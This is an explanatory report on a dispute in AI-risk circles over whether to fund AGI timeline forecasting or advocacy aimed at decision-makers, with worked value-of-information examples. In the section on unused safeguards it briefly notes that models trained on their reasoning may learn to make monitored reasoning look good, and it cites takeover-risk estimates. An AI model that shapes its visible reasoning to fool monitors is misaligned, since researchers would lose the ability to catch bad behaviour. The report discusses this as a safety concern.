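# Better AI forecasts or better-informed decision-makers: which should AI risk work put first?

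## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

People who try to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about how to divide their limited time and money between forecasting and informing decision-makers. Forecasting means estimating how fast AI will progress and when it will have particular effects. Informing decision-makers means helping people in power understand what specialists already believe and persuading them to act on it. The two overlap because a forecast can also be used to persuade, and much of the disagreement is about how well forecasts do that.

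### The exchange of April 2025

The dispute took its present form on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, many of whom work on AI risk. On 9 April 2025 Holly Elmore posted *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) there. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most capable AI models. A timeline here is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level or have a stated effect. The rest of her title was "we already know what we need to know". She argued that the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new estimates of the date should not change what anyone with a sound plan does. She allowed that a careful estimate could still guide a person's own work or help with outreach, and in the comments she called career planning one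 of the better reasons to think about timelines.

Trevor Levin replied two days later under the name tlevin. He worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He had joined in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Trevor Levin*. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its current page *Trevor Levin* lists him as a programme officer who works on grants in US AI policy. Both he and Elmore had a stake in the dispute, since Elmore runs one of the campaigns that would gain if effort moved away from forecasting, and Levin's employer has paid for forecasting research.

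Levin agreed that people plan too much around a single median year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable mental work). But he denied that enough is known, and listed open questions that plans depend on, such as whether the current US administration will make the key decisions. He also rejected the framing that what matters is "us knowing what we know", because most of the people who might take the most important actions do not share, or have not absorbed, the view common among those who have followed AI for years.

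On 14 April Elmore granted that not everyone already knows. She suggested that the real disagreement was probably "who needs to get it and how will they learn it?" She thought the evidence was already good enough to teach the public, and that elites would listen more readily once the public took the risk seriously. She thought Levin wanted a detailed and respectable case aimed at elites. Levin answered on 16 April that there were plenty of ways to reach both audiences without statistical models of timelines. He wrote that perhaps more effort should go to those other ways, to the extent that the same money and talent could do either job, but he was not sure.

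So the two ended much closer than they began. Much of their original disagreement came from the word "we" in Elmore's title. The title's claim is at least arguable if "we" means people who work on AI risk, but Elmore herself did not defend it as a claim about ministers or members of Congress.

In this report, insiders are people who work on advanced AI or its risks, or who follow the evidence closely. Decision-makers are people outside that group, or only partly in it, whose choices can change how AI is built or governed, such as ministers, legislators, officials and company board members. The boundary is sometimes unclear, most obviously at AI companies, where a director may know the technology well but know very little about its risks.

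The argument predates 2025. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a 2022 forum essay, argued that better timelines, though important in absolute terms, are less useful than they first appear. The discussion continued in August 2026, when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), on the mistakes people make with such forecasts.

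### Timelines, distributions and calibration

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that an AI timeline means little unless its author says what event it forecasts. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this high threshold because he wanted to know the date by which today's plans need to have worked. Other forecasters ask when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, or when it will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are different events and may happen years apart.

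Elmore and Levin also used the word "timelines" slightly differently. Elmore complained that she could no longer tell what timelines were leading up to, and that forecasters almost never tie them to actions or to chances to intervene. In his reply, Levin defined a timeline as a probability distribution over when people will make the most important decisions about building transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world on the scale of Ord's threshold). That definition partly answers her complaint, but it also means that part of his case depends on a kind of forecast that her post was not mainly criticizing.

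A timeline can also be either a single year or a probability distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible dates. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027* who is known for expecting AGI soon. Kokotajlo's distribution is for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

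An official who hears "2030" from all this will probably take it to mean something like 2029 to 2031, and will have learned almost nothing about what Kokotajlo believes. Ord works out what the same curve implies for American politics:

| When it arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A campaigner who planned only for the likeliest term would ignore 65% of the probability. The other terms call for different allies and different drafts, and some leave time to train people who are now students. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. The two men are forecasting different events and their distributions overlap heavily, so the gap between 2030 and 2038 is not a straightforward eight-year disagreement.

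Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, giving 20 of the events a 70% chance and the other 20 a 30% chance. If only 10 of the first group happen, she was overconfident about them. If 14 of the first group and 6 of the second happen, she is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who gave all 40 events a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated in that case, because 20 of the 40 happened, but nobody could use his answers to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. People who ask for better forecasts may therefore want better calibration or probabilities that better separate likely events from unlikely ones, and work that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

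AGI forecasts are also hard to check because AGI arrives at most once, and its arrival date would be very little evidence of whether a broad distribution was calibrated. Kokotajlo's interval, for example, includes both 2028 and 2045. The usual workaround is to judge forecasters on many questions that resolve sooner and assume that their skill carries over to the long-range question.

### From a forecast to an effect on the world

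A forecast changes nothing by being correct. Several things have to go right between its production and any effect, and each can fail separately.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone produces the forecast | The range of dates is so wide that it supports opposite plans |
| Insiders believe it | Specialists dispute the model or the definition |
| A decision-maker hears it | It stops with an aide, or the minister takes away the wrong meaning |
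| The decision-maker believes it | She suspects an interest behind it |
| She ranks it above other business | A budget or a war fills the week |
| She has an action available | Nobody has drafted a proposal, or she lacks the legal power |
| She acts | She waits for a colleague or a rival country to move first |

Research on other kinds of warning uses similar divisions. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why foreign-policy makers notice and largely accept some warnings of violence but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) applies that work to COVID-19 and observes that many outside experts are content for officials to hear and understand them, and do not press officials to accept, prioritize and act on their advice.

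Meyer's findings also give reason not to blame the listener too quickly. Across cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, he and his co-authors found that the literature tends to overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade. Too many of the warnings were vague or hedged, so when a minister seems to have ignored the experts, the failure may have come at the first step, in the warning itself.

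Even people who receive the same warning may understand it differently. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which Argentina's national weather service gave a group of decision-makers the same written warning and asked each to draw on a map, without conferring, what it meant. The maps differed widely, even though the hazard was familiar and the text came from an official source. A probability distribution over the arrival of AGI describes an unfamiliar event and has no official source.

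In practice, people do not always follow the steps in order. Scolobig and colleagues set out a model by Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry in which a person who receives a warning first identifies the threat, then judges how far it will affect them, looks for protective actions, compares the options and finally decides when to act. People often break off to look for more information. Later steps can also interfere with earlier ones. Meyer cites a Reuters account that British officials did not examine a lockdown in depth because they at first found it inconceivable. The comparison with storms and epidemics supports the distinctions between the steps, but it does not show how often each one fails for AI.

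The three main views in the dispute differ on where the worst failure lies. The first, which Elmore holds, is that enough is known and insiders believe it, but decision-makers fail to hear, believe or prioritize what insiders have concluded. The second is that forecasts are still too imprecise to choose between plans, and that better ones would change what people should do. The third is that existing forecasts don't suit their audiences. An official might receive a date or a curve with no explanation of what it means for her office or what she could do about it now. Elmore partly agrees with this last view. She wrote in the comments under her post that too many messages about AI risk leave the audience to work out the implications.

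Forecasts can also help by a more direct route, which the table leaves out. Insiders make their own decisions about careers, grants and research topics, and a forecast can improve those even if no minister hears of it. Several of Levin's open questions concern such decisions, including whether to go to graduate school and when philanthropists should spend. The argument that politicians do not read forecasts does not apply to these decisions.

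The last step often depends on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose five ministers each privately believe a forecast of dangerous AI within a few years, but each thinks the other four would find it absurd. None of them will raise it in cabinet. If the prime minister states the forecast aloud there, nobody present learns a new fact about AI, but proposing a response becomes much safer. Outreach can therefore affect even people who already believe the forecast.

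### Three questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether more forecasting is worth its cost. The 2026 essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argued that it is not. Its author, who had for about a year been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and said nobody could point to demonstrably better decisions in return. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, replied that its work had informed frontier AI companies and senior US national security officials, but that much of the detail was confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check that part of his reply. He acknowledged his own stake in the question and conceded that the impact had fallen far short of what he had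 hoped for. The essay's spending total covers forecasting of every kind, including general-purpose platforms and software, so it gives little indication of how much went to AI forecasts. Its author also accepted a correction from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation that he had wrongly credited with millions in funding.

Even if every forecasting grant had been wasted, that would not show that more outreach is worth its cost. The value of outreach depends on whether briefings, campaigns and meetings change what decision-makers do, and on what else the money could buy.

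People also disagree about whether forecasts are good for outreach. Elmore thinks timelines cause panic and invite quibbling, whereas Levin thinks specific claims can shake people out of a vague fatalism and that empirically grounded forecasts have already drawn governments' attention to AGI. Even if forecasts work well for outreach, they might already be precise enough to persuade officials, in which case it makes more sense to publicise them than to refine them. A forecast might also be useful for planning but poor at persuading.

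In the April 2025 exchange, both writers wanted more people in power to understand the risk. They disagreed about whether better forecasts would improve plans, and also about whether forecasts help to convince anyone.

Asking which should come first also assumes that the same resources could go to either, which is why Levin attached that condition to his concession. Funders can move money freely between the two, but people mostly can't switch. A statistician who models AI progress may make a poor lobbyist, in which case moving her would lose the models without adding much advocacy. Time with an official can go to either, and any minutes used to explain a forecast are lost for explaining a bill.

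## The view that enough is known and effort should go to persuading those with power

People who hold this view think that insiders already know enough to decide what to do, and that another forecast will do little to persuade those in power.

### Why a few years either way may not matter

Elmore, who considered the risk already too high by about 2023, thought by April 2025 that AI had more or less reached AGI, so she had little left to learn from a forecast of its arrival. In her view, someone who changes strategy whenever a stronger model comes out has a plan that follows the current trend too closely, and should switch to one that allows for much stronger models from the start. She thinks an indefinite pause is such a plan, because since GPT-4 the case for it has not depended on exactly how capable AI is.

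In a comment under her post, David Manheim applied the same thought to legislation. He wrote that a country facing 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. He added in brackets that the political differences between those dates are important. This is a partial concession to Levin, since any law has to pass under a particular government.

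Michael Dickens, another commenter, argued that no amount of forecasting will ever give people much confidence about how AI will go, so they need plans that work even when the forecast is wrong. He believes that slowing AI down works in more of the possible futures than any other plan, particularly if a treaty makes every developer slow down at once. He grants that a slowdown has downsides and that such a treaty would be hard to get, and he supports peaceful protest to build demand for one. But Dickens still needs a rough forecast, because he has to judge which futures are possible and whether a treaty would help in each.

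Elmore also thinks timeline updates make people abandon good projects. She has seen people give up work that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. Some PauseAI supporters wanted to stop protesting in the street and try to go viral on social media instead. Others who came to her for career advice had ruled out a doctorate, although she thinks a doctoral student can do useful organising long before graduating. They were treating the median forecast date as a deadline, as if work unfinished by then would have no value.

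Suppose a protest group does 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on, up to 5 a year from the fifth year on. Its organiser could instead spend six months finding a faster project that does 3 units a year. Assume that only good done before AGI arrives counts.

| When AGI arrives | Protest group | Faster project |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 6 | 7.5 |
| After 6 years | 20 | 16.5 |
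| Average at even odds | 13 | 12 |

An organiser who planned only for the earlier date would switch, and on average she would be worse off. If she gave the earlier date more than a 70% chance, switching would be the better choice. So Elmore's advice to ignore small updates holds in this example, but a large enough update would change whether she should switch.

### Why forecasting may attract more effort than it deserves

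Elmore suspects that people keep returning to timelines because they want to have the right answer and because the discussion feels like a game. The former top-ranked Manifold forecaster who wants funders to stop paying for forecasting makes the same complaint, and he has been forecasting for longer than most. He compares forecasting to board games, which he also enjoys but does not consider charity. A person can move the odds on an AI question from 57% to 53% and feel that the world now understands AI better. He thinks forecasting suits effective altruists so well that they rarely ask what it has achieved.

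He roughly estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He names recipients and approximate amounts, including tens of millions of dollars for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for the forecasting platform Metaculus, but he gives no full sum. He also guesses, without showing his calculation, that people in the community have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting. He accepts that the early grants may have been sensible gambles, but argues that a funder who gambles on a few large successes has to stop when none appear. He contrasts forecasting with campaigns that got hens out of cages, charities that reduced malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving largely his own view, replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions.

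Money saved on timeline forecasts could also go to other research instead of advocacy. Another commenter under Elmore's post, Matrice Jacobine, passed on a criticism from the blogger nostalgebraist, who thinks the date a timeline model produces depends largely on a few assumptions. These include whether computing power will keep growing as it has and whether AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software. On this view, careful work on the remaining numbers hardly changes the result. If that is right, forecasters are refining the wrong things, and the obvious remedy is to study the big assumptions, whereas Elmore wants people to call their members of Congress.

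### How few people do advocacy

In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, published *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He cites a 2025 estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who writes online as Mass_Driver, that AI governance in the United States employs the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The CeSIA head thinks the ratio should be one to one, or perhaps three advocates per researcher. On these figures, reaching one to one would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy or hiring about 147 new advocates. Both men have an interest in the conclusion. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had failed to win funding. The CeSIA head's organisation does the work he wants more of, and he tells readers to discount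 his argument for that reason.

Dickens reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 review of where to donate, in which he found advocacy far more neglected than research.

In Brussels, companies meet officials about AI far more often than other groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had 10. The Observatory's figure for 2025 is 890 full-time-equivalent lobbyists working on EU digital policy, compared with 720 members of the European Parliament, but it covers all digital legislation and doesn't show how many work on AI. In the United States, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, now also campaign on AI. The CeSIA head welcomes those that support AI safety but thinks they rarely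 reach the officials and advisers he most wants to convince, because they aim at voters.

These counts show that AI safety has few campaigners and that companies get far more of officials' time, but they don't show where one more person would do the most good. If officials ignore the first 55 advocates, they may ignore the next 73 too. Green-Lowe's figure also covers AI governance researchers of every kind, so funders could move dozens of them into advocacy without reducing forecasting.

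Persuasion also seems to take a lot of effort, by the CeSIA head's own account. He expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. He cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on long doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of changing minds, in which ten minutes shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and he asks funders to stop rejecting advocacy groups for repeating what others already say. He also concedes that the effect of advocacy is mostly hard to measure. Many advocates would also fail the standard that the Manifold forecaster applies to forecasting.

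### Cheap safeguards that go unused

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA mainly argues that companies and governments already know of cheap measures that would reduce the risk but do not take them. One is DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended it for years and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but he knows of no country that requires it.

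He can also point to the companies' own practices. In 2024, SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, though companies may do better now. Anthropic has also admitted to accidentally training models, more than once, in a way that rewarded or penalised their written reasoning. Researchers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and they have less reason to trust it if a model has learned to make it look good. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, has described about 40 known measures, none especially hard, that together would remove much of the danger. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures AI companies will find time for.

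The explanation offered for all this is that powerful people have barely heard the case. The CeSIA head estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. He bases this on his own meetings, not a survey. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in exactly one. A commenter objected that many submissions discuss the danger in other words. Using Anthropic's model Claude to check each submission, the commenter found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. The CeSIA head replied that loss of control and existential risk are different things, and that when he reread the likeliest candidates, only about nine wrote of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence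 (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks). His figure of under 1% holds for those narrower concerns, but the commenter's 7% is a better guide to how many of these groups worry about losing control of AI at all.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, has made rough estimates of how much political will might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. His earlier estimate for a world with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown was about 7%. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and his newer figure is about 19%. The estimated benefit of the agreement has therefore fallen from an 84% cut in risk to a 58% cut, which is still very large if it is roughly right. But the essay's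 only number for how much political will matters is itself a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if governments adopt a stated policy.

One commenter doubted that current best practices would be enough, or would even remove most of the risk. SaferAI's ratings give that doubt some support, because a company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would still score only 59%. The CeSIA head replied to the commenter that his claim covered only current and near-term systems, and agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (make sure it does what people want). He also argued that companies would have to adopt the measures before anyone could learn whether they were enough. The evidence would come from outside testing and incident reports, and he does not expect companies to volunteer data that might justify restricting them.

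That is a good answer for measures that produce information. A commenter called Jonas asked a harder question, which was what happens if future systems keep learning after release. Many of today's tests might then measure the wrong thing, and a campaign to make them compulsory could do harm. The CeSIA head agreed that many of today's tests would probably not work on such systems, and said risk management includes noticing when methods start to fail. Legislators who want to require testing therefore need some idea of what kind of AI is coming, even if they don't need to know the year.

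### How Miles Brundage changed his mind

Miles Brundage, who has held both positions, was working on policy at OpenAI when he wrote *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* in July 2022. He argued that surveys and books by respected researchers had already established that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that slightly more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced. He also thought that most of the necessary work was the same across any reasonable range of AGI dates. Companies needed to assess risks more rigorously, governments needed to start regulating, and both needed competent people. He expected the right actions to differ only between extremes, such as AGI in one year versus a hundred.

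His best evidence came from his own job. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but their foresight did not help them prepare very much. Somebody still had to examine each new system, coordinate with other companies, and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions.

Brundage called his argument about the reputation of effective altruism the weakest of his six, and he asked for examples of timeline work that had changed plans for the better. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and long-run risks, answered that the chance of AGI within ten years should affect how much funders spend on projects that pay off only if AGI arrives by then. Brundage replied that he would probably mention this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

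When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had once told effective altruists that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, but had since changed his mind. He still thought that many of the right policies did not depend much on the exact date, but his view of policymakers had changed. In 2022 he had believed that showing people what AI could already do was enough to alarm them. He now thought that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent, and that someone had to explain credibly why it was, using measurements of AI's abilities and projections from them. He gave the example of COVID, which governments had not prepared for even though many people had warned about pandemics.

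Brundage returned to forecasting because he had come to see persuasion as the harder problem. He largely agreed with Elmore that persuasion was missing but, unlike her, thought forecasts could supply it. Still, he wrote that policy might move slowly even if forecasts became very rigorous, and he wanted to find better ways to convey how fast AI was advancing. He also thought that audiences dismissed urgent warnings from AI companies as hype, which was one reason to give the warnings from outside those companies.

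His view of what was still unknown was also mixed. He wrote that in some cases only awareness or political will is missing. For example, he thought Congress should properly fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think more clearly about AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that somebody in government would know where advanced chips go after export. But he considered many other proposals bad or too vague to judge, especially those on competition between countries.

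By December 2024 Brundage sounded much more like Elmore. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model with striking results in mathematics and coding. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he wrote that the evidence was all in the open and that there was no time for "10,000 more papers and 100 more blue-ribbon commissions". He wanted research on what to do once AI had become superhuman, but not on immediate steps such as protecting AI models from theft. He set the end of 2025 as the deadline for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States. But he based that deadline on a forecast that AI would almost certainly be better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years, so a senator who expected this in 2045 would have had little reason to hurry.

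### Whether the risk is known and a pause is the right response

Some critics deny that the risk is known at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the fact that researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Governments have to choose among dangers, and they spend little on the possibility of an alien invasion. Elmore does not need an exact probability, because she could argue that any estimate within a wide range is too high to accept. But an official who thinks the true figure could be one in a million will reject that range. A more precise forecast of when AGI will arrive would not do much to persuade him either, because he doubts whether AGI would be dangerous.

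Other people accept that the danger is serious but question the remedy. The forum essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that even a pause enacted by elected legislators after careful lobbying could do serious harm. If the restricted systems would never have become a hostile superintelligence, the world would have lost economic growth and perhaps medical research for nothing. A pause therefore looks best if AGI is both near and dangerous, and an unneeded pause does more harm the longer it lasts. This makes the case for a pause hard to call independent of timelines, although a shift of a year or two would probably not change the verdict.

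The timing of a campaign for a pause might also matter. A commenter, David Kristoffersson, put to Elmore an argument he attributed to Shulman, that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would help most. Elmore thought trying to time the request was too clever. She argued that spreading the idea early gives people longer to think it over, and that an alarming incident would help the cause mainly among people who had already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents. Will Aldred added that American presidents' victories in Congress tend to make later victories easier. If campaigns work the same way, an early push could build influence, but only if it won something early. Another commenter thought a pause in the near future very unlikely unless AI first became a much more prominent political issue.

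A commenter, calebp, listed reasons why a pause campaigner should care about timelines. She would want to know whether frightening incidents will come before people have lost control, whether progress will be gradual enough for the public to get used to it, and how quickly to use her money and her volunteers' energy. This suggests that she could campaign better with a forecast, but it doesn't show that she should stop campaigning.

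Kristoffersson also argued that the right safety measures and laws depend on the kinds of AI that companies build. Elmore answered that current knowledge is not detailed enough to plan around such differences, and that the only realistic chance of doing good is to slow development and put it under democratic control. If people understand that little about what is coming, a delay is attractive, but it is also harder to know how long a pause would need to last or what conditions would allow it to end.

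Her claim that dates do not matter is easier to defend for smaller requests, such as the two budgets Brundage wanted Congress to raise, than for a pause. If AGI turns out to be thirty years away, larger budgets for the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security will have cost taxpayers some money, whereas an unnecessary pause over the same period could deprive the world of a generation of medical research.

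## The view that better forecasts would still change what people should do

Levin and others who want better forecasts mostly agree with Elmore that dangerous AI may be close, but they say "close" is too vague to plan with. If the important choices about AI could come in two years or in fifteen, an advocate cannot tell which politicians she most needs to know, and a donor cannot tell how much to give this year. A narrower range of dates would help both plan.

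### Levin's five questions

In his reply to Elmore, Levin listed five questions that narrower timelines would help to answer. The first was how many of the key decisions the current US administration will make, since he thought everyone's political strategy, including PauseAI's, should depend on this. As an example, a commenter called OscarD said that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party should lean further towards the Republicans the more likely she thinks it is that transformative AI will arrive by January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. He gave the Democrats about an even chance of holding the presidency after that.

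On OscarD's assumption, Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 64% chance that a Republican will be president when AI matches top human experts (28% for the current term plus half of the remaining 72%). Someone who gave the current term only 10% would get 55%. A lobbyist who can get to know only one party should choose the Republicans in both cases. An organisation that employs people to work with both might move one post in ten from one party to the other. So even a large disagreement about dates changes this plan only a little.

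Levin also asked whether the people who make the most important decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025. A well-argued article may still be on their minds if they decide soon, but if they decide in fifteen years, the effort of writing it might do more good in research or in training people. His third question was whether the decisions might come so soon that someone considering graduate school or technical training would lose more by being away than she would gain by studying.

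The fourth was when philanthropists should spend. Levin thinks there are several good reasons to spend later, but that they become much weaker if the key decisions fall within the next few years. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, applied this to Open Philanthropy, Levin's employer. He wrote that a few people there seemed convinced that AGI was near, but that its overall spending did not reflect this, because a great deal of money went to causes unrelated to AI. For that reason, he was happy for it to pay for more research into timelines. A funder of that size could lose far more by getting the date badly wrong than it would spend on the research.

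Finally, Levin asked how closely the most transformative models will resemble today's. The answer determines how much current technical safety research is worth, because a method for inspecting today's language models may not work on a system with a different design.

Caleb Parikh, who comments as calebp, suspected that work on a pause depends on timelines much more than Elmore thinks. He asked when frightening incidents might come, what a campaigner should prepare before one happens, and how large a part AI will play in ordinary life over the next few years. Suppose an incident is eighteen months away. The campaign needs a draft bill and people ready to explain it on television, and it can put off founding local groups. If the incident is eight years away, the local groups should probably come first. Elmore could ask for the same pause in both cases and still need to spend her budget differently.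 Parikh also thought that discussing timelines helps people build better models of how AI develops and where its risks come from, and that those models affect many decisions.

Rough forecasts are enough for this. Neel Nanda agreed with Elmore that people talk about timelines far too much, but thought it does matter for decisions whether AGI is about 2, 5 or 20 years away, or much further off. He thought finer distinctions often don't matter, and that the evidence is too weak to do much more than give each possibility a decent probability and adjust the weights a little. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people in effective altruism should check whether their plans still make sense. General movement-building, for instance, now looked less attractive compared with direct work on AI. But he didn't think anyone should revise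 their plans every month, which was the habit Elmore most disliked.

Better forecasts might also narrow the argument over whether AI is dangerous. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, notes that even people who are fairly sceptical of extinction risk often expect AGI within ten years. Its author suspects that the remaining disagreement over how large the risk is, and what governments should do about it, is still mostly about timelines. If so, forecasting only when AGI will arrive would not settle the disagreement, because people can agree on that date and still disagree about how long the later stages will take.

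### How much a forecast is worth

Decision theory offers a way to measure the value of information, meaning how much the expected result of a decision improves because someone learns something before making it. For perfect knowledge the formula is:

Value of perfect information = E[max over actions of U] − max over actions of E[U]

Here U is how good the result of an action is, and E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. In the first term, the person learns which future she is in and then chooses the best action for it, while in the second she has to choose one action before she knows. The difference is the most any forecast could be worth to her.

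Suppose a campaign group thinks the key decisions about AI have a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late. It has two plans and can afford only one.

| | Early (40%) | Late (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: lobby the present government | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Plan B: train future officials | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

Without a forecast, the group should choose plan A, which has an expected value of 5.8. With a perfect forecast, it would choose A in the early case and B in the late one, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 3.0.

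A real forecaster makes mistakes. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, whether the decisions will come early or late. She will say "early" 46% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). When she does, the chance of early decisions rises from 40% to about 61%, and plan A is worth 7.26. She will say "late" the other 54% of the time. The chance of early decisions then falls to about 22%, and the group does best with plan B, which is worth 6.67. On average the group gets 6.94, so the forecast adds 1.14.

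If the group also had a plan C that yielded 7 whether the decisions came early or late, it would choose C without a forecast. If the forecaster said "late", it would stay with C, because 7 is more than 6.67. If she said "early", it would switch to A and gain 0.26. She says "early" 46% of the time, so her forecast would be worth only 0.12. This puts a number on Elmore's claim, since the same forecast loses about nine-tenths of its value once the group has a plan that works well on any timeline.

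How much value is left depends heavily on how good the forecaster is.

| How often the forecast is right | Worth with plans A and B | Worth with plan C as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.80 |

With plan C available, a forecaster who is right less than two-thirds of the time is useless to the group, because nothing she says would change its choice. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time is worth more to this group than the 70% forecaster was to a group without plan C. So Elmore's argument works well against weak forecasts but much less well against very good ones. How good AI forecasters are has to be judged from their track records.

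Her argument also depends on plan C being available. Suppose plan C is a pause, and an unneeded pause does the harm that critics expect, cutting the plan's payoff in the late case from 7 to 4. Plan C would then be worth 5.2 on average, less than A or B, so the group would drop it and the 70% forecast would be worth 1.14 again. On the original figures, though, a group that had only A and B would gain slightly more by thinking of plan C (1.2) than by buying that forecast. People who design new policies may therefore deserve the money more than forecasters or lobbyists.

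These figures apply only if somebody carries out the plan. Suppose the group can only advise an official, who acts on its advice with probability s, and that ignored advice is worth nothing. With plans A and B, the advice is worth 5.8s without the forecast and 6.94s with it, so the forecast adds 1.14s. If the group spent the same money on outreach and raised s by five percentage points, it would gain 0.05 × 5.8 = 0.29. The forecast is the better use of the money only when s is above about 25%. With plan C, the forecast adds 0.12s and five more points of s add 0.35, so the forecast adds less than the outreach whatever the value of s.

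This helps explain why people who plan careers and people who lobby governments can disagree sharply about forecasting. A student usually acts on her own conclusion about whether to take a degree, so her s is close to 100% and she gets nearly the full value of a useful forecast. An advocate who gets half an hour with a minister's chief of staff may have an s of 2 or 3%, and should work on raising it first.

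The model leaves out a good deal, including any difference in cost between the two purchases. If the price of the forecast would raise s by ten points instead of five, the forecast is the better purchase only when s is above about 51%. On the other hand, thousands of people can use one published forecast, while a meeting reaches one office.

A better forecast may also raise s, the share of the group's advice that officials act on. Suppose s is currently 10%, and a careful forecast makes the group credible enough to raise it to 13%. The forecast would then add 0.32 in total, more than the 0.29 from outreach. Brundage came to believe roughly this about policymakers. A forecast can also lower s, if an official hears a range from 2027 to 2050 and decides that the matter can wait. Officials are more willing to support some plans than others. If an official would readily pay for training but would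 never support emergency legislation, a forecast that favours emergency legislation may not help her adviser.

### Dating the decisions instead of AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show when anyone will have to choose between two plans. Levin addresses this problem in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a proposal for his employer's newsletter. He thinks people should normally forecast "when the most important decisions will get made", regardless of what AI can do by then.

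These decisions are probably spread over many years. People have probably made some already, and they will make others shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Levin therefore objects to treating the arrival of AGI as a deadline after which no work matters.

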